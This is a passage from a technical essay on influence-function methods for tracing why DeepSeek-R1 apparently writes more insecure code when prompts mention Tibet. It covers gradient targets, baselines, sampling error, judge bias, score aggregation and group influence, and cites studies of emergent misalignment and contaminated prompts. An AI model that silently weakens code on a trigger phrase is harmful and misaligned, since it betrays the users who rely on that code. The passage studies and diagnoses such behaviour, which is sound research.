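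2. Replace ∇p with p ∇log p. The two are equal because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p.
3. Read the result as an average. Each term now carries the weight p(y | x), which is how often the model writes y. Therefore ∇F = E[v(y) ∇log p(y | x)], where E means the average over the model's own outputs.

The investigator can estimate the gradient of the average verdict without differentiating the judge. They sample outputs, collect the judge's verdict on each, multiply each verdict by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and average the products. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the log-derivative trick, and the estimator REINFORCE, and use it to raise an expected reward.

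The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. This means that ∇log p is zero on average, and the average of its product with the verdict is a covariance:

∇F = Cov(v, ∇log p) = F(1 − F) × (average gradient of flawed outputs − average gradient of secure outputs)

Anything equally common in flawed and secure outputs therefore cancels in expectation.

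An invented model with two parameters shows how. The first parameter is the log-odds of hard-coding a password, which happens in 19% of programs. The second is the log-odds of opening with a comment, which happens in half of flawed programs and half of secure ones. For the first parameter, ∇log p is 0.81 for a flawed program and −0.19 for a secure one. The average of ∇log p times the verdict is therefore 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154, the rate at which the flaw probability rises with this parameter. For the second, ∇log p is 0.5 with a comment and −0.5 without. Flawed programs are split evenly between these values, so the same average is zero.

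The derivation also explains why the summed loss works better on the model's own samples. The sum of ∇log p over the 68 flawed outputs, divided by 250, is already an unbiased estimate of ∇F. With programs from elsewhere, ∇log p no longer averages to zero, and the sum includes every difference between those programs and what the model usually writes.

For DeepSeek-R1, the log-probability has to cover the whole output, including the reasoning that the model writes before the program, because the choice to leave out a security check may occur there. The investigator also has to decide how to treat refusals, since CrowdStrike found that the model refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. If a refusal counts as an output without a flaw, documents that make refusals more likely will seem to improve security. The investigator can instead use the flaw rate among actual programs, F. In the gradient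 of F, each flawed program has a weight of 1 − F, each secure program −F and each refusal zero, all divided by the share of outputs that contain a program.

### Noise and baselines

The estimate is correct on average, but any one sample can be far off. If 28 of 48 flawed programs happened to open with a comment, the estimated gradient for the second parameter would be 0.016 instead of zero. In a real model, errors like this affect the gradient estimates for billions of parameters. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) rejected raw expected reward as a target for reinforcement-learning agents partly because its high variance made the influence scores noisy.

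The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, b, from every verdict:

∇F = E[(v(y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)]

Subtracting a baseline b from each output's score doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log p, and therefore b∇log p, averages to zero over the model's outputs. The baseline may depend on the task but not on the particular output. With b = 0.19, each flawed program has a weight of 0.81 and each secure program has a weight of −0.19. The secure programs now contribute too, and any gradient component shared by all outputs cancels almost exactly within the sample.

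The baseline helps more when flaws are more common. If the size of an output's gradient is unrelated to its verdict, the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to F without a baseline and to F(1 − F) with b = F. At a flaw rate of 19%, the baseline therefore removes only 19% of the variance. Counting secure programs instead would give the same gradient with the opposite sign, but the variance without a baseline would be more than four times as large, and the baseline would remove far more of it.

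Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a separate baseline for each task is better. With five outputs per prompt, an investigator can compare each verdict with the average of the other four. If all five verdicts agree, the task contributes nothing. This would happen on about 35% of tasks if every task had a flaw rate of 19%, and on more if the rates varied.

Long outputs add further noise. The variance of ∇log p is a sum over the tokens, so if ten tokens in a program of a thousand determine whether it is secure, about 99% of the variance may come from the others. Nautiyal observed the same difficulty when the direction of the learned behaviour was visible in the gradients of the relevant tokens but got lost in those of whole responses. One method ranked responses with "QZXBT" above those without it 62% of the time, but 53% of the time on fresh responses from the same model. Chance would give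 50%.

In practice, the investigator can keep the sampled outputs and their weights fixed and use the sum of (v − b) log p as the target. This target is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so software written for single completions can handle it. Hu and colleagues use a target of this form.

### The rate with the trigger phrase minus the rate without it

In the CrowdStrike case, what needs explaining is the gap between two flaw rates, so the target that fits is the difference

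D(θ) = F(θ, with the trigger phrase) − F(θ, without it)

computed on the same fifty tasks. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two rates. A document's influence on D is therefore its influence on the first rate minus its influence on the second. (Combining scores after computing them separately for each output raises other issues, which come later.)

Features that flawed and secure outputs share cancel within each rate. Subtracting one rate from the other also removes any effect that makes flaws more likely by the same amount with and without the trigger phrase. For example, if a set of old tutorials with hard-coded passwords adds one percentage point to both rates, its influence on D is zero.

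The effects of general documents cancel in the subtraction only if they change both rates by the same number of points. If the tutorials instead shift the log-odds of a flaw equally in both conditions, their effect on each rate is proportional to F(1 − F), which is 0.198 at 27.2% and 0.154 at 19%. The difference is 0.044, so about a fifth of the tutorials' effect on the rate with the trigger phrase remains after subtraction. An even larger share remains for documents whose removal would halve every flaw rate, because removing them would also halve the gap in points.

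An investigator who wants to explain the relative gap can use log F(with) − log F(without) as the target. Its gradient divides each rate's gradient by the rate, so effects that change both rates by the same proportion cancel. With a difference in log-odds, equal shifts in log-odds cancel instead. All three targets are reasonable, but they can rank documents differently, so the investigator should choose one before looking at the results.

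Documents about insecure code can also remain in the difference when the trigger phrase changes what kind of program the model writes. If the words "industrial control system" lead to more programs in C, documents with insecure C code will raise the first rate more than the second. These documents do contribute to the gap but have nothing to do with Tibet. Comparing against prompts that mention an industrial control system but no place would remove most of this effect.

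### Sampling error

Before attributing the difference, it is worth asking how precisely 250 outputs per configuration can measure it. If the outputs are independent, the standard error is

√(0.272 × 0.728 / 250 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 250) = 0.0375

or 3.75 percentage points. The observed difference of 8.2 points is 2.2 standard errors from zero, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 16. If the trigger phrase had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

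That would be modest evidence for a single planned comparison, but CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations. If none of the other 120 differed from the baseline, on average three or four of them would still show a gap this large by chance. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would require a gap of about 3.5 standard errors.

The outputs aren't fully independent either, because each configuration runs the same fifty tasks five times each. The calculation slightly overstates the error for those fifty tasks, since differences in difficulty between tasks affect both rates alike. It may understate the error for coding tasks in general, because the trigger phrase may have a large effect on some tasks and none on others. Nobody outside the firm can calculate the correction without figures for each task.

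The experiment's design suggests a better target, which is the difference between pooled outputs with and without a phrase such as "based in Tibet". CrowdStrike lists thirteen named organisations, twelve other contexts (including no context) and nine geopolitical endings (including none). If the firm used the named organisations alone and combined each of the other contexts with every ending, there would be 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 configurations, which matches the published number. In that case, 3,000 outputs would include "based in Tibet" and 3,000 comparable outputs would not. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 1.1 points instead of 3.75. This larger sample may be the basis for the firm's statement that mentioning Tibet had a statistically significant effect, although it doesn't publish the pooled rates.

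A gradient estimated from the same 500 outputs is less certain than the difference itself. A training document's score is also an average over these outputs. Each output contributes its verdict minus the baseline, multiplied by the match between its gradient and the document's (after correcting for curvature). If the match has a standard deviation of 1 across outputs, the score's standard error is again about 0.0375. Even if the document has no connection to flaws in the baseline condition, the match would need a correlation of about 0.17 with the verdicts under the trigger phrase for the score to reach two standard errors.

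An investigator may search millions of documents. Among a million with no effect on the gap, about 23,000 on average would score more than two standard errors above zero, so the top of the ranking could be mostly chance matches. With 25,000 outputs per configuration, the standard errors would be ten times smaller, and a correlation of 0.017 would be enough. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can generate these outputs.

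The investigator should compute the target from fresh outputs. If they picked a configuration because its flaw rate was unusually high, the rate was probably high partly by chance, and a gradient computed from the same verdicts would partly reflect that chance. Sampling more outputs reduces uncertainty about this one trained model, but doesn't show how the target would vary between training runs.

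### How the judge's errors enter the target

A language model judges the outputs, so the target is the rate at which it labels them flawed rather than the true flaw rate. The gradient of this rate is the gradient of the true flaw rate plus the gradient of the judge's average error.

Errors that are equally likely on every output do little harm. At 91% accuracy, the measured rate is 0.09 + 0.82 F, where F is the true rate. The gradient therefore shrinks to 82% of its true length but keeps its direction, so the ranking of documents is unchanged.

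If comments about Tibet make the judge harsher, however, documents that lead the model to write such comments will score highly without making any program less secure. Subtracting the rate without the trigger phrase wouldn't correct this, because the model hardly ever writes those comments without the phrase. Averaging over more outputs would reduce the noise but not the bias. An investigator could instead strip comments and place names from every program before the judge sees it, and have people check equal numbers of programs written with and without the trigger phrase.

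CrowdStrike's check doesn't show whether this happened. Besides the accuracy of 91%, the firm reports an F1 score of 0.89, which combines the share of flagged programs that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that the judge flagged. On 85 programs, these two figures imply eight errors and between 31 and 34 correctly flagged programs. More than a third of the checked programs were therefore vulnerable, compared with 19% to 27.2% in the results for DeepSeek-R1. The check may have counted flaws that weren't "severe", or included programs from weaker models. Either way, the judge's accuracy on the outputs that make up the target is unknown.

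### Expected reward as a target in published work

The closest published match is *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which trained robots to imitate human demonstrations and studied how each demonstration affected the robot's expected success. Success is judged over a whole attempt and can't be differentiated, so *CUPID* uses the same trick. The influence of a demonstration on expected success is the average, over many attempts, of the outcome (1 for success, −1 for failure) times the demonstration's influence on the log-probability of the robot's actions.

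One of their tests resembles the trigger-phrase problem. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each way of pulling occurred more often with a certain background colour, although the colour was irrelevant to the task. With a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts. After the researchers filtered the demonstrations by their influence scores and retrained the robot, it succeeded in 21 of 25.

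In simulated tasks, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 100 attempts, far fewer than the calculation above suggests are needed for code. But Agia and colleagues had at most a few hundred demonstrations per task and only needed to separate helpful from harmful ones. They still warn that the scores can have high variance when there are few attempts.

Others have used expected reward with language models, mainly to choose training data. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scored mathematics problems by how well their gradients matched the gradient of expected correctness on a validation set. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 800 science questions, sampling eight answers to each and subtracting the average reward. The resulting models were tested on coding, but the target included no code.

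Research on insecure code has used other quantities. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, sample several programs for each prompt and estimate how far the model's parameters would move if it trained on those programs. They then compare the average size of this movement between a suspicious batch of prompts and a harmless one. This can show that a batch contains prompts that lead to insecure code, but it doesn't trace the flaws to training documents. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, trace insecure code to fine-tuning examples, but they start from one reported completion and use code search and a language model's judgement instead of gradients. Neither study uses code quality as an expected-reward target or attributes a difference in flaw rates between two kinds of prompt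 to training data.

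## How should scores from many outputs be combined?

If an investigator scores a training document against 500 sampled programs, the document has 500 scores, but a ranking needs only one. The simplest way to combine them is to take the average. For influence functions this average has an exact meaning. With N outputs and their targets f₁ to f_N,

(1/N) Σ (−∇fᵢ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)) = −((1/N) Σ ∇fᵢ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

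The left side is the average influence of document z on the N targets, and the right side is the influence of z on the targets' average. The equality still holds if each output has a weight, such as its verdict minus the baseline. It also holds for EK-FAC and TracIn.

The investigator can therefore add up the weighted gradients first and compare only the sum with the training documents, as a single query. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad advice, after which it often gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another language model score each answer from 0 to 9. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for its question, and added the 440 weighted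 gradients into one query.

The equality fails for methods with a non-linear step, such as TRAK, which shrinks scores. With a threshold of 0.02, scores of 0.03 and 0.01 shrink to 0.01 and 0, which average 0.005. Averaging first gives 0.02, which shrinks to 0. Cosine similarity, which divides a dot product by the lengths of both gradients, also breaks the equality if the investigator applies it to each output separately. Dividing the combined query by its own length is harmless because it scales every document's score by the same factor.

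### What an average hides

A document that scores +5 on half of the outputs and −5 on the other half averages zero, the same as a document with no effect. Zero is the right answer for the flaw rate, since removing the document would fix about as many programs as it would break. But the document may still help explain what the trigger phrase does. If the phrase adds flaws to 40 programs and removes them from 20, an average shows only the documents that contributed to the net increase of 20.

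A single output can also dominate the average. Suppose 249 outputs have gradients of length 1, one has a gradient of length 20, and all of them point in unrelated directions. The long gradient accounts for 400/649, or 62%, of the squared length of the sum. The top-ranked training examples would mostly explain that one output.

The following invented example has two documents and three flawed outputs. A higher score means that the document contributes more to the flaw.

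| Document | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Mean | Outputs on which it scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −1 | −1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A ranks first by mean score, but B ranks first by majority vote because it scores higher on two of the three outputs. If the scores are exact and these three outputs are all that matter, the mean gives the right ranking, and removing A would reduce the average more. If the outputs are a sample from many more, A's lead means little, because the standard error of its mean is 3.3.

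The vote is useful for a diffuse drop, where many tasks each get slightly worse, because it favours documents like B, whose effect doesn't depend on one unusual program. It is a poor choice for finding the cause of a rare severe failure. If output 1 is the only program that exposes a customer database, the investigator needs to find A, which the vote discards. The mean keeps A in this example but would dilute its effect in a larger sample. With 250 outputs, a document that scores 50 on the severe failure and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.2, less than a document that scores 0.3 everywhere. The investigator should therefore score the output with the rare failure separately.

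You can check whether the scores from different outputs agree before averaging them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) computed the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on 80 questions, then correlated the document scores for every pair of questions. Questions that required the same type of reasoning with different numbers had positively correlated scores. For insecure code, programs with hard-coded passwords might form one cluster with correlated scores, and programs that fail to check their input might form another. It would then make sense to average the scores within each cluster separately.

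### Ranks and votes

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) compared three ways of combining scores to find harmful training examples. The outputs were predictions on a validation set, which is data held back from training. The first method was the plain mean. The second ranked all the training examples by their influence on each validation example, then added up the ranks. The third was positional voting. For each validation example, it gave k votes to the training example that looked most harmful, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. The main experiments used k = 30.

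They tested four models, from RoBERTa-Large with 355 million parameters to Mistral 7B with 7 billion, on eight language-understanding tasks such as judging sentiment or grammaticality. For each task they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels. They fine-tuned the model, scored the training examples, removed the 30% that looked most harmful and trained again, repeating this with ten random seeds. The scores came from TracIn, cosine similarity and DataInf, an approximation to influence functions that takes little compute.

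The table shows the win rates for Mistral 7B. A configuration's win rate is how often it led to higher test accuracy than another configuration on the same task with the same seed. Removing examples at random had a win rate of 0.43.

| Method and layers | Mean | Rank sum | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf, first eight layers | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| DataInf, all layers | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| TracIn, first eight layers | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
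| TracIn, all layers | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Cosine, first eight layers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Cosine, all layers | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

For DataInf on the first eight layers, voting raised accuracy on all eight tasks, by 2 to 6 percentage points. The change was larger for TracIn on all layers. On the sentiment task, filtering by TracIn's mean scores gave 73.9% accuracy, below the 80.8% from random removal, while voting gave 90.7%. But voting made cosine similarity perform worse, possibly because cosine similarity already removes differences in gradient size. Voting then has less dominance by large gradients to correct, but still discards information.

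The gains were less consistent on the other models. Voting helped TracIn on RoBERTa-Large and Llama-3.2 1B, but accuracy sometimes fell on the grammaticality and duplicate-question tasks. On Llama, rank sums worked slightly better than voting for DataInf. No method beat random removal on Llama with plain averaging, but voting with cosine similarity did when Vitel and Chhabra used only one type of weight in one of two middle layers.

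An influence score adds up one contribution per layer, so choosing which layers to include is also a question of aggregation. Earlier researchers recommended the first layer, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, because training gradients cancel less there. Vitel and Chhabra found that cancellation correlated little or not at all with accuracy after filtering. The best layers were usually early or middle attention layers in the larger models and later ones in RoBERTa-Large. Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly, so a sum over layers can hide differences between them, as an average over outputs can.

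The rank and vote methods also left out validation examples that the model got wrong, whereas the mean included all of them. This filter alone can't explain the gains from voting, because rank sums used it too and did worse than the mean for DataInf.

These results don't transfer directly to explaining a flaw rate. A fifth of the training examples were mislabelled, and a mislabelled example tends to harm many predictions in a similar way, so voting gives it a high score. The documents behind an eight-point gap could be a tiny fraction of a pretraining collection, or could each have a tiny effect. A ballot with 30 places has room for 0.7% of 4,500 training examples, but for almost none of a million documents. Ignoring wrong predictions also has no sensible equivalent, because the investigator wants to explain the flawed programs. Vitel and Chhabra tested generated text, in grammar and mathematics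 exercises, but they used it only to compare layers, not to compare voting with averaging.

Voting can also identify a document as a cause of flaws when it has no effect on the flaw rate. Suppose 90% of programs begin with an import statement, whether or not they are flawed, and a document makes that opening slightly less likely. The flaw rate doesn't change, and the document's average score is zero. But the document makes most secure programs slightly less probable, and each of those counts as a vote that it causes flaws. At a flaw rate of 19%, it would get about 75 of every 100 votes. Averaging avoids this mistake because the few programs without an import statement have larger gradients, which balance the rest.

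Voting works better when each vote comes from a whole task. For each of CrowdStrike's fifty tasks, the investigator can average the scores with and without the trigger phrase, subtract the second average from the first, and rank the documents by the difference. Features unrelated to the flaws then cancel in expectation before the vote. But with only five outputs per prompt, each task's ranking would be very noisy.

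### What votes no longer estimate

An investigator can use a document's average influence to predict how much the flaw rate would change if developers removed the document, but cannot do this with a vote count. If A's score on output 1 rose from 9 to 90, its mean would rise from 2.33 to 29.3, but B would still win by two votes to one. An investigator also cannot add up votes to predict the effect of removing many documents together.

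Rank sums also depend on which other documents are in the comparison. In the example with A and B, if a document gets one point for every document it outscores on each output, B has two points and A has one. Suppose the comparison also includes documents C and D, which score 5 and 4 on output 1 but less than −1 on the other outputs. A then outscores three documents on output 1 and two on each of the others, for seven points. B outscores none on output 1 and three on each of the others, for six. A now ranks above B, although neither document's scores have changed.

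This is a practical problem because investigators usually score only a sample of the pretraining data, and a different sample could reverse the order of A and B. Their mean scores don't depend on which other documents are in the sample. Votes by task are therefore most useful for checking whether a document with a high average affects many tasks or only a few, while the average should still be used to estimate the document's effect on the flaw rate.

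### Length and gradient size

Longer outputs can count for more than shorter ones if the target is a sum over tokens, and for less if it is an average. If tokens contribute independently, the gradient of a sum over T tokens grows in proportion to √T, while the gradient of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A program four times as long as another then counts twice as much under the sum and half as much under the average.

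The gradient of the flaw rate requires summing over each output's tokens. Dividing each output's gradient by its length T changes the target to the average of (v − b)/T, where v is the verdict and b the baseline. A training document could lower that average just by making flawed programs longer. Rescaling every output's gradient to the same size, to keep a few outputs from dominating, also changes the target. Sampling more outputs reduces the influence of any single one without changing the target.

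Normalising makes more sense when the goal is to choose training data that improves several skills at once. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found that influence scores varied widely in size between seven benchmarks and between questions in the same benchmark. They selected 10% of a fine-tuning collection for a model with 8 billion parameters. Selecting by the sum of the scores gave an average result of 44.6, slightly below the 44.9 from random selection. Selecting by each example's highest score on any question gave 45.0. Standardising the scores for each question first, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, raised this to 45.6.

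Cosine similarity should remove the effect of length on gradient size, but Dai and colleagues still found that benchmarks with shorter answers had higher influence scores. The correlation between answer length and influence score was −0.77 across six of the seven benchmarks, but only −0.08 across individual questions. They suggest that averaging over tokens may also affect the direction of a gradient, which cosine similarity can't correct.

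Dividing scores by the size of the training document's gradient is a separate choice, and it can reverse a ranking. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured how 200 fine-tuning examples changed a simple linear model of when a language model refuses requests. After they divided the scores by gradient size, the new scores had a correlation of −0.80 with the original ones. The division also reversed the expected order of refusals and helpful answers, so they kept the original scores.

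Even with equal sizes, gradients may agree just because the outputs share an answer format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON, a structured data format. Across eight models, gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine of about 0.4 after correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark with different types of format had a cosine near zero.

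If this also holds for code, averaging scores over only the 68 flawed programs could favour documents that look like answers to coding requests, because all 68 share that form. Voting would not help, since the same kind of document would rank highly for every program. Subtracting the scores for secure programs in the same format should remove much of the problem. Kim and colleagues' result may not fully apply to EK-FAC, because they compared gradients without correcting for curvature.

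### Comparing two halves

An investigator can test whether a ranking depends on which outputs were sampled by splitting the outputs at random into two equal halves, building a combined query from each, and scoring the same documents with both. This takes two queries instead of one. If both halves use the same baseline, the average of a document's two scores is its score on the full sample, so the final ranking doesn't need a third query.

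Let r be the correlation between the scores from the two halves of the sample. If each half's scores consist of the same signal plus independent noise, averaging them keeps the signal and halves the variance of the noise. The expected correlation between the full sample's scores and those from another sample of the same size is then 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.67 for r = 0.5 and 0.18 for r = 0.1.

The top of the ranking needs a separate check, because an investigator will read perhaps a hundred documents out of a million. If two rankings were unrelated, their top hundreds would share only 0.01 documents on average. Even ten shared documents would be strong evidence of a common signal, although the other ninety in each list would differ.

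An investigator can split the outputs by putting different samples from the same tasks in each half, which tests for sampling noise. Assigning each whole task to one half is stricter, because it also tests whether the ranking applies to tasks outside the sample.

Paulo and colleagues ran a similar check with queries built from 22, 36 and all 44 of their questions. For each query, they split the training examples into ten groups by score and trained a separate model on each group. The relationship between a group's score and its model's rate of harmful answers was very similar for all three queries. Queries built from one of three question categories also worked nearly as well for the other two. These results are encouraging for broad behaviours, but the 22 questions were part of the 44. The effect was also much easier to detect than a gap of eight points, because around 45% of answers were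 harmful after training on the bad career advice.

Agreement between halves can't reveal an error that affects both, such as a judge that is harsher on code that mentions Tibet. The choice of attribution method is another shared source of error. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studied models for tabular data, measured how stable rankings were across training seeds and checkpoints. Influence functions scored 0.85 and TracIn 0.80, but two methods can each be this stable and still disagree about which training data matter.

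## What happens when the cause is spread over a very large number of documents?

Even an accurate and stable ranking explains little if the top documents account for only a small part of the effect. Their share depends on how concentrated influence is, which Grosse and colleagues measured for single completions.

### How concentrated influence is

They used their 52-billion-parameter model to score more than 5 million training sequences of 512 tokens each, then examined the 500 highest scores for each query. For most queries, these scores followed a power law, in which the number of sequences above a given score falls by the same factor each time the score doubles. Very high scores are rare under a power law, but far more common than under a bell curve. For three queries, the fitted curve had such a heavy tail that its standard deviation was infinite.

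With the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query, so the other 99% accounted for 48% to 88%. In a talk about this work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) says the influence could have come from a few memorised texts or from a tiny contribution by every text, and that the result was "something kind of in between".

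In the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, no training sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 1 adds only 1 to the completion's log-probability, far less than the increase a model needs to learn to write a long completion. For example, an untrained model that chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a 100-token completion a log-probability of about −1,080, while a trained model might give it −100. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these completions from many sequences together, not from one or a handful.

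This conclusion is plausible, but low scores alone don't prove it. Influence functions give each copy of a heavily duplicated text a low score, even if the model learned the completion mainly from that text. There was also an exception in one of the smaller models, with 810 million parameters, where a text about the rock band Nickelback scored 2.57 for a joke answer that mentions the band, mostly because the text and the answer share words.

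The percentages count only positive scores. Some such restriction is necessary, because the influences of the whole training set add up to zero at an exact minimum, and a share of zero is meaningless. But Grosse and colleagues warn that counting only positive scores may make influence look less concentrated than it is. Suppose a million texts have scores of 0.001 or −0.001 at random, and another hundred have scores of 1. The random scores typically add up to within about 1 of zero, while the hundred add up to 100. If only positive scores count, the random ones add up to about 500, and the hundred texts' share falls from nearly everything to about a sixth.

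For a flaw rate, influence is probably less concentrated than for a single completion, because averaging dilutes high scores on individual programs.

### Why a list of top documents may say little

Suppose 100 documents each add 0.01 percentage points to the gap between the flaw rates with and without the trigger phrase, and a million others each add 0.000007 points. The hundred documents add 1 point and the million add 7, making a gap of 8. Ranking the documents by contribution would put the hundred first, and an investigator who read them might find a convincing explanation, but removing them would close only an eighth of the gap.

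The scores are estimates. Suppose each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.0007 points, a hundred times the true effect of one of the million documents. Any single document's score is then useless. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the scores are added, so the standard deviation of the total error grows only with the square root of the number of documents. For the million documents it is 0.0007 × 1,000 = 0.7 points, compared with a true combined effect of 7 points. An investigator could therefore be confident that the million documents matter together without knowing whether any particular one does.

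A random sample of 10,000 of the million documents would be too small to show this, because the standard error of the average score would be 0.000007 points, as large as the average itself.

Systematic errors don't cancel when scores are summed. If every score is too high by 0.000007 points, the sum is 14 instead of 7, although this bias is only a hundredth of the random error and would be almost impossible to detect in individual documents. Errors proportional to the true effect do less harm. If every score is 30% too low, the sum is also 30% too low, but the ranking of groups stays the same.

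Errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because the investigator compares all documents with the same query gradient, which is estimated from a limited number of outputs. If the sampled flawed programs happen to contain more C code than usual, every document with C code may score slightly too high. In the example, a correlation of just 0.0001 between the errors of any two documents would raise the error of the sum from 0.7 points to 7, as large as the effect. The investigator could reduce this shared error by sampling more outputs, but not by scoring more documents.

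### Removing documents together

The sum is also only a prediction of what would happen if developers removed all these documents. *Group influence* is the effect of adding or removing a whole set of training examples together, and the first-order formula for a group is

−∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ)

where the sum runs over the group's members. The same inverse Hessian multiplies every gradient, so the group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores.

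Real effects need not add up in this way. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 again, whose mean is 3.

| Numbers removed | New mean predicted by adding influences | True new mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 3 and 6 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Removing 3 alone doesn't change the mean, because 3 equals the mean. But removing 6 lowers the mean to 2, and then removing 3 lowers it to 1.5. Even if we add the true effects of removing each number separately, 0 and −1, we predict a mean of 2 instead of 1.5. Better scores for individual documents therefore can't fully solve the problem.

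Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions predict the effect of a group of training examples. They used logistic regression, a model simple enough to retrain thousands of times. For each of five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most groups were deliberately made up of related examples, such as those with similar features or gradients. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But the predicted effects were often much different in size from the actual ones, and usually too small.

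The predictions were not reliably too small when removing a group lowered the loss on a test example. A flaw rate may behave similarly, since it can't fall below zero no matter how many harmful documents developers remove. When developers instead add a group, the predicted effect tends to be too large.

The theory does not guarantee such high correlations. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the predicted effects of some groups had the wrong sign. They also showed that the underestimate can be severe when the removed group consists of copies of one example. The actual effect is then approximately the predicted effect divided by 1 − s, where s is the copies' share of the curvature in that example's direction. If s is 10%, the actual effect is about 1.1 times the prediction, but if s is 80%, it is about five times the prediction.

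A million documents are a tiny share of a pretraining collection, but they could supply most of the curvature in directions that matter mainly for text about Tibet. Adding up their scores would then greatly understate the effect of removing them all. The ranking of groups could also change, because s differs between groups.

One correction is to recompute the curvature from the data that remain. In the example, removing 3 and 6 leaves half the original curvature, so dividing the predicted change of −0.75 by 0.5 gives −1.5, the exact change. For a large model, however, this requires computing a new inverse for every group.

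Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, avoid computing the new inverse by making two corrections. They first divide the first-order effect by the share of the data that remains, which alone gives the correct mean of 1.5 in the example. They then add a term that compares the group's average curvature with that of the whole training set, which is zero in the example because every number has the same curvature. When they removed half of a set of handwritten digits in a logistic regression test, second-order scores had a correlation with the true effects over 55% higher than first-order scores did.

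With these second-order corrections, the most influential group of a hundred documents isn't necessarily the hundred with the highest individual scores, because a group's effect depends on pairs of documents. But in a small neural network, both the first-order and second-order scores underestimated the true group effects, and neither correlated significantly with them.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, tried a different correction. They split a group into clusters of examples with similar estimated effects on the parameters, calculated each cluster's contribution, and adjusted the clusters' weights to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. In small image models, this predicted the group's effect better than a plain sum. However, they tested random groups and compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining.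 The results may not apply to a coherent set of news articles in a language model.

The closest evidence from language models is about choosing pretraining data. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) took a partly trained model, trained it further on pairs of texts, and measured how much each pair changed the loss on a set of reference tasks. They then trained a second model to predict these changes from the two texts. With its initial parameters, the second model gives the second text's influence full weight if the texts are unrelated, no weight if they are identical, and double weight if their representations point in opposite directions.

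Choosing texts by individual influence and by group influence led to different selections after about a hundred texts, less than one training batch. For a model with 412 million parameters, the average benchmark score was 0.214 with random selection, 0.223 with individual influence and 0.235 with group influence. With 1.4 billion parameters, the scores were 0.295, 0.303 and 0.307. Interactions between texts therefore matter in language models too, although accounting for them brought a smaller gain in the larger model. These experiments measured the effect of adding texts to a partly trained model, which can differ from the effect of leaving them out from the start.

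### Learning group effects by retraining

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, learned group effects directly from retraining. They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and recorded how confidently each network classified each test image. For each test image, they fitted a *datamodel*, which gives every training image a weight and predicts a network's confidence by adding up the weights of the images that network was trained on.

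On new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true results, which were averaged over 100 networks for each half. Ilyas and colleagues also removed between 10 and 1,280 specifically chosen images from the full training set. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98, and of 0.94 on a collection of satellite images. Group effects in neural networks can therefore be close to additive when each example's weight is estimated by retraining.

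A datamodel's weights depend on how much data each network is trained on. In the four-number example, suppose we fit a datamodel to the means of all six pairs. One that starts at 3 and adds −1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 predicts those means exactly. It correctly predicts 1.5 for 1 and 2, the pair left after removing 3 and 6. But it also predicts 1.5 for 1, 2 and 3 together, whose mean is 2.

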